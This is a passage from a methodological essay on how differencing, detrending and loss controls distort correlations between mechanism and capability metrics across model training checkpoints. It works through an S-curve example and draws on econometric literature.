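First differences would thus give a correlation between about −0.23 and 0.26 in 95 per cent of such runs, although the two metrics contain exactly the same curve. A researcher who saw the correlation disappear after removing the trend would learn nothing about the mechanism, because this result is equally likely whether g(t) is general progress or a slow co-development. Averaging over repeated runs would eventually reveal the remaining correlation, but its expected value would reach two standard errors only after more than 300 runs. The researcher could instead measure more precisely, but the noise would have to fall from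 0.05 to 0.006 to raise the correlation of first differences to one half.

The negative autocorrelation also causes false positives. A test that treats the 99 changes as independent uses a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.12, so at the 5 per cent level it gives a false positive in about 11 per cent of pairs of independent noise series. In the simulations of Ventosa-Santaulària and colleagues, differencing series with little persistence raised the false positive rate from about 6 per cent to between 9 and 12 per cent.

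### Why denser checkpoints make it worse

Saving more checkpoints during a run makes the signal in first differences even harder to detect. If the run in the S-curve example had 200 checkpoints instead of 100, the curve would rise half as much between neighbours. This would cut the variance of its changes to a quarter, while independent noise would stay as large as before. The expected correlation would fall from 0.014 to about 0.003, but the standard error would fall only from 0.12 to 0.09.

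Positive correlation between the noise at nearby checkpoints weakens this effect but does not reverse it. If the correlation decays over a time τ, so that ρ = exp(−h/τ) for checkpoints a time h apart, then for small h the variance of the changes in the noise is about 2σ²h/τ. This variance shrinks in proportion to h, while the variance of the changes in a smooth rise shrinks faster, in proportion to h².

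*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a study of image-generating models, measures late-stage jitter as the spread of the weights across 20 consecutive saved checkpoints, because longer gaps would include systematic movement. The spread was largest when the learning rate stayed constant and smaller when it decayed. First differences taken while the learning rate is high and constant are therefore likely to contain more jitter than those taken during the final decay.

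Extra checkpoints don't add much to a correlation of levels either. *On the Probability Distribution and Null-hypothesis Testing of Cross-correlation for Light Curves* (2026) deals with the changing brightness of active galaxies. It shows that when two series vary slowly compared with the sampling interval, the variance of their correlation no longer depends on that interval. Dense checkpoints are still useful because the researcher can average the metric over neighbouring checkpoints before differencing.

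Checkpoint spacing can affect results even without randomness from batches. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) trained small models on the full training set at every step and extracted the main directions in which the weights moved from one checkpoint to the next. The five leading directions found with checkpoints 200 steps apart had an overlap of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those found at 100 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the overlap with the 100-step directions was only 0.53. Anyone who reports a result from first differences should therefore give the gap in training steps or tokens, since "one checkpoint" doesn't specify it.

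### Uneven spacing

Many public checkpoint collections are dense at the beginning of training and sparse later. The Pythia models, for example, have checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A plain first difference of such a series mixes changes over a single training step with changes over 1,000 steps.

First-differencing removes linear trends only when checkpoints are evenly spaced. If two metrics rise steadily by a and b per training step, their changes over a gap of h steps are ah and bh. When the gaps vary, both changes vary in proportion to h, so they correlate perfectly, but only because of the checkpoint schedule.

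Dividing each change by the length of its gap solves that problem by giving a rate, but it magnifies the noise in the short gaps. With independent noise, the rate over one step is 1,000 times as noisy as the rate over 1,000 steps, so a few early values can determine the whole correlation. Dropping checkpoints from the dense part until the spacing is even, or analysing the two parts separately, is usually better. Wang, Tang and Qi restricted their analysis to points 1,000 steps apart, from step 7,000 to step 129,000.

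### Differences over longer gaps

A long difference, x(t) − x(t − k), makes a slow rise easier to distinguish from noise. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, its variance in the difference is 2σ² for every gap k, while the change in the curve grows with k. The table shows this effect in the S-curve example.

| Gap in checkpoints | Differences available | Differences without overlap | Expected correlation |
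|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 95 | 19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 0.84 |

The 80 observations behind the correlation of 0.81 overlap heavily. The change from checkpoint 1 to 21, for example, shares 19 of its 20 intervals with the change from checkpoint 2 to 22. If the two metrics were unrelated random walks, the autocorrelations of their 20-checkpoint differences would fall linearly from 1 to 0 over 20 lags. Bartlett's formula would then give a standard error of about 0.40, the same as for six independent observations, which would put 0.81 only about two standard errors from zero. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the autocorrelation of two series approaches 1 and they become equivalent to a single observation, too few to estimate a correlation. The long differences in the example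 do reflect one event, since each metric has a single hump, in the middle of the run.

Lengthening the gap also brings back some of the trend that differencing was meant to remove. The correlation of 0.81 comes from g(t), which may only be general progress. Differencing removes a linear trend at any gap, but not a rise that speeds up and slows down. A long difference therefore excludes movement much slower than the gap but keeps movement on about the same timescale. It also completely removes some periodic movement, such as a wave with a period of 20 checkpoints when the gap is 20.

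Averaging before differencing uses the data better than taking plain differences over five checkpoints. If the researcher averages the S-curve series in separate blocks of five checkpoints and takes the changes from block to block, the expected correlation is 0.63 instead of 0.25. There are 19 changes, and with independent noise the standard error of the correlation is about 0.28.

The values in the table range from 0.01 to 0.84 for the same data, so a researcher who tries several gaps can get almost any answer. The hypothesis or the design of the training run should determine the gap, as in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, which looked at changes over one epoch in its 90 fine-tuning runs. The noise estimate then shows whether the gap is long enough. In the example, the noise in a difference has a standard deviation of 0.07, and even where the curve is steepest, it takes at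 least three checkpoints to change by that much.

### How noise shrinks a regression slope

Some studies report a regression slope, which is how much the capability metric changes per unit of the mechanism metric. Differencing distorts this slope as well, and Griliches and Hausman calculated the size of the distortion in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (1986).

Suppose that the capability y depends on the true strength z of a mechanism, y = α + βz + η, where η is unrelated to z. The researcher measures x = z + v, where the noise v has variance σ² and is independent of everything else. The slope from a regression of Δy on Δx is Cov(Δy, Δx) / Var(Δx). Noise in the mechanism metric adds nothing to the covariance, which is βVar(Δz), but it does add to the variance in the denominator. In a long series, the slope therefore approaches

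β × Var(Δz) / [Var(Δz) + 2σ²(1 − ρ)]

Noise in the capability metric makes the slope less certain but does not shrink it. A correlation shrinks because of noise in either metric.

If z has a stable variance, Var(Δz) is 2Var(z)(1 − ρ_z), where ρ_z is the correlation of z between neighbouring checkpoints. The formula then implies that first-differencing shrinks the slope more than a regression in levels does whenever ρ_z is greater than ρ, meaning the mechanism is more persistent than the noise. This is nearly always true when the mechanism develops slowly and the metric is computed from fresh random inputs at each checkpoint.

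Griliches and Hausman illustrated this with the employment and output of 1,242 American manufacturing firms from 1972 to 1977. Firms hire for the output they expect, so temporary swings in actual output act like measurement noise. In theory, the slope of employment on output (both as logarithms) should be about 1 or higher. It was 0.97 across all observations, 0.48 for one-year changes and 0.73 for changes over the full five years. Permanent differences between firms could have inflated the first slope but not the other two, because they cancel out when changes are calculated. Only noise of some kind, or a delayed response, would explain why the one-year slope was so much lower than the five-year slope.

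That gap between the two slopes contains information about the noise. If the noise is independent from one period to the next, it adds the same amount, 2σ², to the variance of short and long differences, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

β = (long covariance − short covariance) / (long variance − short variance)

In this formula, the covariances are between changes in x and changes in y, and the variances are of changes in x. The formula gives a slope of 0.79 for the firms. This result depends on the noise being independent and the slope being the same in all years. Griliches and Hausman tested whether the slope was the same in all years and rejected it, with the recession year 1975 differing noticeably from the others.

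In the S-curve example, the expected slope is 0.98 in levels, 0.01 in first differences and 0.81 in differences over 20 checkpoints. The subtraction gives (0.0207 − 0.0001) / (0.0257 − 0.0051) = 1.0, which is the correct slope. But it corrects only for noise, and the slope would also be 1 if general progress drove both metrics and the mechanism had no effect.

### Cochrane's money-demand case

In *A Brief Parable of Over-Differencing*, the economist John Cochrane (2018) gives an example in which differencing almost eliminates a well-supported relation. When interest rates rise, holding cash becomes more expensive, so people hold less of it and each dollar changes hands more often. The velocity of money (national income divided by the stock of money) should therefore rise with the interest rate. Cochrane regressed one on the other using American data from 1959 to 2011.

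| Form of the data | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.136 | 0.77 |
| Quasi-differences | 0.043 | 0.25 |
| First differences | 0.018 | 0.09 |

The standard textbook argument favoured differencing. The regression relating velocity to the interest rate in levels had residuals with an autocorrelation of 0.86, which made its t statistic of 30 worthless. Quasi-differencing subtracts part of the previous value, here about 86 per cent, and first-differencing subtracts all of it. Both removed most of the relation. When Cochrane plotted four-year changes instead, velocity and the interest rate again moved visibly together.

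Cochrane gives two reasons for the collapse. First, a small independent measurement error in each series hardly affects the levels but swamps the quarterly changes. Second, people take time to reorganise their finances after rates move. A regression in levels captures roughly the full eventual response, whereas a regression in first differences captures only the part that arrives within the same quarter. The slope of 0.018 may be a fair estimate of that immediate response, but it is a poor estimate of the long-run relation that the theory describes.

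Granger and Newbold argued for differencing on the grounds that if a theory is true of levels, an equivalent theory is true of changes, so an analyst loses nothing by modelling both. To show how misleading levels can be, they cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous spending, in which the corrected R² dropped from 0.99 in levels to −0.03 in changes. Their argument is algebraically correct, but the equivalence holds in practice only if the model has the timing right and the data contain little noise. Cochrane's example shows the same kind of drop in a relation that there is good reason to believe in. A collapse after differencing is therefore weak evidence that the original correlation was spurious.

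Cochrane defends levels only conditionally. Nearly all the variation in that regression comes from one long rise and fall of interest rates with a peak around 1980, which makes it "basically two data points". A correlation that rests on a single rise in a training run has even weaker support. An alternative to differencing is to correct the standard errors for autocorrelation. This reduced the t statistic from 30 to about 8, though Cochrane considers even that correction too weak. *The "spurious regression problem" in the classical regression model framework* also favours autocorrelation corrections, on the grounds that first-differencing wastes information whenever the errors are less persistent than a random walk. Granger and Newbold rejected any universal rule and advised interpreting the results for levels and changes together. Error-correction models, which econometricians developed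 later, combine levels and changes in a single regression.

Cochrane also suggests a simple test, putting the source of the variation into words. In levels, the claim would be that models with stronger induction heads gain more from context. In first differences, the claim would be that when induction heads strengthen more than usual between steps 41,000 and 42,000, the gain from context also grows more than usual between those steps. Few theories of how a mechanism supports a capability are precise enough to predict that.

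### A delay of one checkpoint

Timing errors can eliminate a correlation between first differences even without noise. Suppose that a mechanism metric moves in independent random steps and that the capability metric always equals the mechanism metric's value at the previous checkpoint. The levels are almost perfectly correlated, but the first differences have an expected correlation of zero, because each change in the capability metric matches the previous change in the mechanism metric and is independent of the current one. With differences over k checkpoints, the correlation is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.95 for k = 20.

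Such a delay may be real, if other parts of the model need time to make use of a new mechanism, but it may also come from the analysis. If the two metrics' steps are perfectly correlated and each step is independent of the last, evaluating the metrics half an interval apart lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Smoothing only one metric, with an average over the latest five checkpoints, lowers it from 1 to 0.45. The correlation is much less sensitive when the metrics move smoothly, and shifting one of the S-curves by a single checkpoint would barely change it.

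The remedy is to correlate the changes at several lags, pairing each change in the mechanism with earlier and later changes in the capability. The threshold for significance then has to be stricter, because with eleven lags, from five checkpoints earlier to five later, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one correlation passes a 5 per cent test by accident.

### Jitter that affects both metrics

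Jitter in the weights can also create a correlation between first differences, if it makes both metrics dip at one checkpoint and recover by the next. If the noise in the two metrics correlates at c, the correlation of their first differences becomes

[Var(Δg) + 2cσ²] / [Var(Δg) + 2σ²]

When the curve changes little between neighbouring checkpoints, this is almost exactly c. In the S-curve example, setting c = 0.4 raises the correlation of first differences from 0.01 to 0.41, more than three standard errors from zero, while the correlation of levels rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. The 0.41 has nothing to do with how either metric developed, since two metrics that had stopped improving altogether would give a correlation of 0.40. A researcher could easily mistake it for the part of the relation that remains after removing the trend.

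Some metrics are more likely to share jitter than others. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested for dependence between outcomes by continuing to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Scores on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge depended on each other, and dependence between benchmarks appeared slightly stronger when training resumed from step 1,000,000 than from step 100,000. The same tests found no dependence among separate experiments, such as adding noise to the embeddings and planting data meant to make the model reveal its prompt. Metrics that draw on the same abilities seem most likely to share jitter, so metrics for a mechanism and the capability it supports probably do.

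Jitter reverses itself, which distinguishes it from lasting change. If each change in the mechanism is paired with the next change in the capability, jitter that is independent across checkpoints produces a correlation of −c/2, or −0.2 in the example. A lasting joint step doesn't produce this negative correlation. The covariance of differences over longer gaps provides a second check, because shared jitter contributes 2cσ² at every gap, while lasting joint movement usually contributes more as the gap widens. In the example, jitter adds 0.002 at every gap, and the curve adds 0.0001 at a gap of one checkpoint, 0.006 at ten and 0.021 at twenty.

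Using separate texts for the two metrics removes shared sampling errors but not shared jitter. Measuring the mechanism at odd-numbered checkpoints and the capability at even-numbered ones removes shared jitter if neighbouring checkpoints are far enough apart for their jitter to be independent. This halves the time resolution and introduces a small delay, which matters little when development is slow. It would also discard a real effect if a batch of training text had disturbed the mechanism and the capability had dipped as a result. To test for such an effect, the researcher would have to intervene, for instance by restoring the mechanism's earlier weights at the disturbed checkpoint and checking whether the capability recovers.

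## Subtracting a fitted trend in training time

Time detrending subtracts a smooth curve fitted to the whole run from the value at each checkpoint, and it changes the noise much less than first-differencing does. Subtracting a fitted straight line from 100 checkpoints removes about 2 per cent of the variance of independent noise, whereas first-differencing doubles it. But the researcher has to choose the curve, and in the S-curve example the correlation can be almost anywhere between 0.95 and 0.02, depending on that choice.

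### Residuals and the equivalent regression

To remove a linear trend, the researcher regresses each metric on a constant and training time t, then correlates the two sets of residuals. A quadratic trend adds t² to both regressions, and a cubic trend also adds t³. A logarithmic trend uses log t instead of t.

Many studies instead put time into a single regression of the capability metric y on the mechanism metric x:

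y = α + βx + γ₁t + γ₂t² + … + error

The slope β equals the slope from regressing the residuals of y on the residuals of x. The metric x is the sum of its fitted trend and its residual. The fitted trend is a combination of the time terms, so those terms can absorb it, leaving β as the coefficient on the residual. That residual is uncorrelated with every time term, so its coefficient is the same with or without them. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Ding (2020), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, traces to a 1907 paper by Yule. By the same argument, the correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation of the metrics, controlling for the time terms.

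Results from these methods therefore don't corroborate one another. In *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, Wu and Summa (2026) followed an image-generating model through training and compared its loss with a score based on the gradients of its output layer. As evidence that the two are linked, they cite detrended correlations, a regression with the training step as a covariate, and a partial correlation controlling for the step. If the detrending was linear in the step number, all three results come from the same calculation.

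The theorem is algebraic and holds for any data, so it doesn't help in choosing which time terms to include. It applies only to terms fitted by ordinary least squares. With a local smoother, such as a moving average, the two methods generally give slightly different slopes.

Standard errors need a small correction, because software that receives only the residuals doesn't account for the trend coefficients already estimated from the data. Ding shows that, with n checkpoints and K trend coefficients (counting the constant), the conventional variance of the slope is too small by a factor of (n − K − 1)/(n − 1). With a cubic trend and 100 checkpoints, the standard error is 2 per cent too small. With the 15 or so checkpoints that Olsson and colleagues had for each large model, it would be about 15 per cent too small.

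### Steps, log steps and checkpoint numbers

A metric with a linear trend in steps gains the same amount every 1,000 steps, while one with a linear trend in log steps gains the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. In the Pythia models, whose checkpoints run from step 0 to step 143,000, the step number doubles about ten times between steps 1 and 1,000 and about seven times after that. A logarithmic trend therefore completes 58 per cent of its rise by step 1,000, when a linear trend has completed less than 1 per cent. If two metrics both grow quickly at first and then slow down, a straight line in steps fits them badly in the same places, and this shared misfit makes their residuals correlated.

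The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so a researcher who uses log steps must either drop the step 0 checkpoint or add a constant to every step number. The choice of constant affects the shape of the time variable early in training, where log(step + 1) and log(step + 1,000) are quite different. The researcher can also use the checkpoint number instead of steps or log steps. On the Pythia schedule, the checkpoint number behaves like log steps up to step 512 and like steps from step 1,000 onwards. All three time variables put the checkpoints in the same order, so they are equivalent if the researcher converts all variables to ranks before removing the trend.

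### The S-curve example after detrending

The calculation for levels also applies to residuals. Let R be the variance of the curve g(t) that remains after the fit. The expected correlation between the two metrics' residuals is about R / (R + 0.0025), ignoring the small amount of noise that the fit removes.

| Trend removed | Share of the curve's variance removed | Variance left (R) | Expected correlation |
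|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.151 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| Linear | 95% | 0.0078 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic | 95% | 0.0078 | 0.76 |
| Cubic | 99.5% | 0.00068 | 0.21 |
| Fifth-degree | 99.96% | 0.00006 | 0.02 |

The quadratic term adds nothing because the second half of the curve mirrors the first. If the rise had come earlier or later in the run, the quadratic term would have absorbed part of it too.

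The 0.76 that remains after a linear fit comes entirely from the difference between an S-curve and a straight line. In both metrics, the curve starts about 0.16 above the fitted line, dips 0.12 below it near checkpoint 34, rises 0.12 above it near checkpoint 67 and ends 0.16 below it. If g(t) is general progress, the linear fit has not removed all of it, even though a researcher might report that the association "persists after detrending".

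A cubic follows the S-curve closely, so subtracting it removes nearly all of the curve. With about 96 independent values, the standard error of a correlation is 0.10, and only about half of such runs would show a significant correlation at the 5 per cent level. If g(t) is a slow co-development, subtracting the cubic removes what the researcher wanted to study.

A correlation requires detrending both series in the same way. For a regression slope, detrending the explanatory variable is crucial but detrending the outcome is not, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. In the S-curve example, the expected slope after removing a linear trend from both metrics is 0.76. Leaving the capability metric untouched doesn't change the slope, but it lowers the correlation to 0.20 because that metric still contains the whole rise. Detrending only the capability metric gives a badly wrong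 slope of 0.05.

### A nuisance trend and a real one look the same

Fitting a trend doesn't help separate general progress from slow co-development, because if both produce the same series, they also produce the same fit. The researcher chooses to call the fitted part a trend and the residual a signal.

A better fit doesn't establish which trend to subtract either. In the S-curve example, the cubic term would be highly significant, and the usual model selection criteria, which weigh fit against the number of terms, would typically favour a fifth-degree polynomial. That polynomial would describe the metric best, but subtracting it leaves an expected correlation of 0.02.

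*Spurious Regression*, a chapter of econometrics notes, advises suspicion of the original result if the time trend is significant and adding it changes the result substantially. That advice would count against the relation in the S-curve example under either explanation, so it can't help choose between them. The notes also give a better reason to include a trend, which is that a trend can hide a relation. If a mechanism metric climbs steadily while the capability metric has no trend, the climb dominates the mechanism metric's variance and may hide a clear connection between that metric's deviations from its trend and the movements of the capability metric.

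Controls of this kind can substantially lower a correlation in real models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies how Pythia 1B matches brackets. The paper reports two measurements for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at all 154 checkpoints. The Fisher trace measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the component's weights shift slightly. The ablation effect measures how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.59, and it fell to 0.15 after controls for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

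The three controls were added together, so the drop does not show how much the training step contributed. Under the same controls, another measure, the gain Fisher, kept a median correlation of 0.98 with the ablation effect. The gain Fisher describes how strongly the predictions respond to scaling a component's output slightly up or down. This is mathematically close to a small ablation, so one would expect the two to move together even in their short-term changes. Removing a smooth trend preserves a relation between short-term changes, but it may remove one that consists mainly of a slow rise.

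Subtracting a smooth function of time does not remove irregular movements that affect every component at once, and these can contribute to the correlation that remains. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, with the same controls, Ji and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.51 between a component's Fisher trace and its own ablation effect. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced that effect with the median across all components.

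### Smooth trends fitted to wandering series

So far the metric has followed a smooth curve with noise around it. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) examines series that are random walks instead. A random walk has no trend to remove, but a straight line still fits it quite well, because over any finite stretch the walk usually ends some distance from where it began.

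Because the fit has removed the overall tilt, the residuals then tend to swing slowly from one side of zero to the other and back. Nelson and Kang showed that the residuals appear to contain a cycle with a period of about 0.83 times the length of the series. In a run of 100 checkpoints, a researcher would see a wave lasting about 83 checkpoints and might look for the phase of training that caused it, even though the detrending created it.

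*Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) found that time "explains" about 44 per cent of the variance of a trendless random walk, regardless of the walk's length. Conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend in such a series, and correcting for autocorrelation only partly solves the problem. A significant time term is therefore poor evidence that a metric has a trend worth removing.

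Pairs of detrended random walks can also show spurious correlations. Each residual series contains one slow wave of about the same length, and with so few swings in a run, the two waves often line up by chance. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària (2011), in *A Simple Test for Spurious Regressions*, worked out how strict a test must be to allow for this. They remove a linear trend from both series, regress one set of residuals on the other, and divide the t statistic by the square root of the number of observations. For series of 100 values, the result must exceed 0.92 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. This requires a t statistic above 9.2 instead of the usual 2, or a correlation between the residuals above about 0.68. One in five unrelated pairs would have a t statistic above 5.8 in absolute value.

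Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària applied the test to an example of Yule's, which compares the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate between 1866 and 1911. The two series have a correlation above 0.95, but the test found no significant relationship. The test would be less useful in the S-curve example, where the expected correlation of 0.76 after a linear fit exceeds the threshold of 0.68, yet g(t) could still be general progress. The test helps rule out accidental alignment between two wandering series, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

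It can be hard to tell whether a metric wanders or follows a smooth trend. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària cite a result by the econometrician Peter Phillips that a random walk can be written as an infinite sum of smooth functions of time with random coefficients, so a trend with enough terms can imitate any wandering path. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) found that standard F tests discriminate poorly between the two cases, but that the Durbin–Watson statistic is a valuable indicator. This statistic is the sum of the squared changes between successive residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is about 2(1 − r), where r is the lag-one correlation of the residuals, so it is near 2 for independent residuals and near 0 for residuals that wander.

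In the S-curve example, the statistic is about 0.5 after a linear fit, about 1.6 after a cubic and about 2 after a fifth-degree polynomial. The low value after the linear fit correctly indicates that slow movement remains. A low value is a good reason to distrust the ordinary significance test, but it doesn't justify adding terms until the residuals look independent, because that also removes any slow co-development.

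### Moving averages and the white-noise check

The researcher can estimate the trend at each checkpoint from the values around it, instead of fitting one formula to the whole run. The simplest local smoother is a centred moving average. Others, such as LOWESS, fit a line or curve to the neighbouring checkpoints and give the nearest ones more weight.

The width of the smoothing window determines how much slow movement is removed as trend. Subtracting a five-checkpoint average from a wave that spans a run of 100 checkpoints leaves 0.4 per cent of its amplitude, while subtracting a 51-checkpoint average leaves 38 per cent. A narrow window therefore works much like first-differencing. In the S-curve example, a five-checkpoint average follows the curve so closely that the expected correlation between the residuals is practically zero. A wide window leaves more of the slow movement in the residuals,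 but it lacks some neighbouring checkpoints near both ends of the run, so the estimate there depends on how the smoother handles missing values.

Subtracting a local smoother also leaves a pattern in the residuals that researchers can mistake for a property of the data. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) describe an example from their own work in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*. Their method saves computation by no longer training on examples whose loss has settled, and part of its theory assumes that the noise in an example's loss is independent from one epoch to the next. To test this assumption, they took the losses of individual examples in an image classifier from epoch 101 to epoch 200, subtracted a five-point moving average, and measured the autocorrelation of the residuals. The autocorrelation was −0.298 between neighbouring epochs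 and −0.348 between epochs two apart, which looked like strong evidence against independence.

Those values are almost exactly what the filter does to pure noise. Subtracting a five-point average from a series gives a residual of

0.8 × (the current value) − 0.2 × (each of the two values before and the two after)

Suppose the original values are independent with variance 1. Each residual then has variance 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. Neighbouring residuals share four original values, and multiplying the matching weights gives a covariance of 0.04 − 0.16 − 0.16 + 0.04 = −0.24. Residuals two places apart share three values and have a covariance of −0.16 + 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.28. Dividing these covariances by 0.80 gives autocorrelations of −0.30 and −0.35.

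Shoeb and colleagues then repeated the test with a linear trend. The autocorrelations were −0.025 and −0.023. Independent random values (white noise) gave about −0.021 and −0.019 after the same linear fit. With 1.9 million pairs of residuals, even −0.025 differed significantly from zero, but most of that value came from the detrending. The independence assumption was therefore nearly correct.

The same artefact affects correlations between two metrics. If both contain only independent noise, the expected correlation after subtracting the moving average is still zero, but the autocorrelations make the sample correlation more variable. For 100 checkpoints, Bartlett's formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 instead of 0.10, so about 10 per cent of unrelated pairs appear correlated in a nominal 5 per cent test.

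It isn't always possible to calculate such effects by hand, especially when an analysis combines averaging, detrending and ranks. Anyone can simulate them, though:

1. Generate two independent series of white noise with the same number of checkpoints, the same spacing and the noise levels estimated from the real metrics.
2. Run them through every step of the real analysis, including any smoothing and any search over lags or degrees.
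3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and compare the real result with the spread of the simulated ones.
4. Do the same with pairs of independent random walks.

The last step is necessary because the problem that Nelson and Kang described does not appear with white noise. Linear detrending barely changes white noise, and with 100 checkpoints the simulated correlations would rarely exceed 0.2. With random walks, one pair in twenty would have a correlation above 0.68. Metrics from a real run probably fall between these two cases. A correlation above both thresholds is unlikely to be an artifact of the analysis, but if it exceeds only the lower one, how likely that is depends on how persistent the metrics are.

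### Choosing and reporting the degree

The researcher should choose the polynomial's degree based on a claim about timescales, before looking at the detrended correlation. A polynomial of degree d can follow roughly d/2 complete waves across the run, so a cubic can absorb most movement with a period longer than about two-thirds of the run, or 67 checkpoints out of 100. The S-curve takes about 44 checkpoints to climb, like half of a wave with a period of 88, so a cubic can absorb most of it. A cubic is therefore unsuitable if the hypothesis concerns a development this slow, and so is any local smoother that can follow the climb. A cubic does less harm when the hypothesis concerns a jump within a few checkpoints, although it can't follow the jump and will leave a matching misfit before and after it in both metrics.

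The same problem arises in climate economics, where studies of how weather affects economic growth often give each country its own quadratic time trend. In *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2025) argue that these polynomials are arbitrary and induce correlations between distant years. This happens because a few unusual values at one end of the series tilt the fitted curve everywhere. Schötz and colleagues replaced the polynomials with flexible nonparametric trends and tested whether climate variables could predict growth in data not used to fit the models. Mean annual temperature, a standard explanatory variable, had no predictive power.

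Prediction on unseen data would also be a useful test for checkpoint studies if it checks whether adding the mechanism metric improves predictions of the capability in a new run, compared with the time trend alone. But if researchers chose the trend's degree by how well the trend predicts the metric, the S-curve example would again lead them to a curve flexible enough to absorb the shared rise.

If several seeds are available, the researcher can avoid choosing a formula by subtracting the average of all runs at each checkpoint from every run. Climate studies similarly often remove whatever all countries have in common in a given year. The remaining correlation shows whether runs in which the mechanism developed unusually early also gained the capability unusually early. This comparison is more informative than any within a single run, but the subtraction also removes any joint development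 that follows the same schedule in every run.

With a single run, it is best to report results for trends of several degrees. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, for instance, reports correlations after linear, quadratic and logarithmic detrending for 90 fine-tuning runs. The report should specify the time variable (including any constant added before taking logarithms), the share of each metric's variance that each trend removed, the Durbin–Watson statistic of the residuals and the thresholds from simulated noise.

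The residual variance also shows how high the correlation could have been. If the noise in the two metrics is independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the residual variances are v₁ and v₂, even a perfectly shared signal would give a correlation of only about

√[(1 − σ₁²/v₁)(1 − σ₂²/v₂)]

After a cubic fit to the S-curve example, both residual variances are about 0.0032 and both noise variances 0.0025, so the ceiling on the observed correlation is 0.21. An observed correlation of 0.21 would therefore be the highest possible. After a linear fit, the ceiling is 0.76, so the same correlation would mean that the two metrics share little of their remaining movement. Researchers who want to avoid polynomials often use the loss in place of time, on the grounds that it tracks the model's progress more directly than training time does.

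## Controlling for the training loss

Loss-based detrending removes the part of each metric that the model's loss predicts. The loss may be the training loss, computed on the batches the model is learning from, or the validation loss, computed on held-out text. Validation loss is usually better for a checkpoint series because the researcher can evaluate every checkpoint on the same text.

Unlike training time, the loss depends on what the model learns, including the mechanism under study. Controlling for the loss can therefore remove a real effect, and in some circumstances it can create a correlation that didn't exist.

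### Residuals, partial correlations and equal loss

The simplest way to control for the training loss is to regress each metric on the loss and correlate the two sets of residuals. This is the same procedure as time detrending, with the loss in place of time.

A partial correlation gives the same number without the residuals. If r_xy is the correlation between the two metrics, and r_xL and r_yL are their correlations with the loss, then

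r_xy·L = (r_xy − r_xL r_yL) / √[(1 − r_xL²)(1 − r_yL²)]

The numerator of the partial correlation subtracts the correlation the metrics would have if they were related only through the loss. The denominator rescales the result to the variation the loss doesn't explain. For example, if two metrics correlate at 0.90 with each other and each correlates at −0.90 with the loss, their partial correlation is (0.90 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.47.

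Researchers often compute partial correlations from ranks to allow for curved relationships. If the loss falls at every checkpoint in a single run, its ranks are the checkpoint numbers in reverse, so controlling for the loss is identical to controlling for time.

An alternative to regression is to compare checkpoints or models that have the same loss, and see whether those with the stronger mechanism also have the greater capability. This doesn't require a linear relation between the loss and either metric, but it does require several runs, because a steadily falling loss passes each value only once. Within one run, checkpoints with nearly equal loss are mostly neighbours, and comparing neighbours has the same noise problems as first-differencing.

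### Why use the loss instead of training time

The number of training steps is a poor measure of progress when runs differ in learning rate or data. Suppose two runs follow the S-curve from the running example, but one reaches the midpoint at checkpoint 40 and the other at checkpoint 60. At checkpoint 50, both metrics are about 0.73 in the faster run and 0.27 in the slower one. Controlling for time does not remove this difference, so pooling the runs would give a positive correlation even if the metrics only followed general progress. Comparing the runs at equal loss does remove it, provided the loss follows the same curve. Controlling for the loss also helps within a single run when progress is uneven, for example when the loss falls quickly as the learning rate decays, because a smooth function of time would miss such a drop.

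There is good evidence that the loss tracks capability across runs. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) compares training configurations for models that both interpret and generate images. The final loss had a rank correlation of −0.93 with a score combining the two abilities. The configuration with the lower loss had the worse combined score in only 90 of 1,953 pairs. But the loss a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of only −0.42 with the eventual score, so the loss measured present ability much better than later ability.

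The relation between loss and capability also depends on the capability. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and found that loss on the type of text used in training closely tracked loss on other text, such as program code, but did not reliably predict how well the models performed after fine-tuning on a new dataset. For a capability like this, the loss may be a weak stand-in for general progress.

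Another reason to control for the loss is that it is easy to measure and already familiar, so a mechanism metric that gives the same information adds little for anyone who wants to predict capability. If the metric still predicts capability among models with the same loss, it contains information that the loss does not, whatever the causal explanation.

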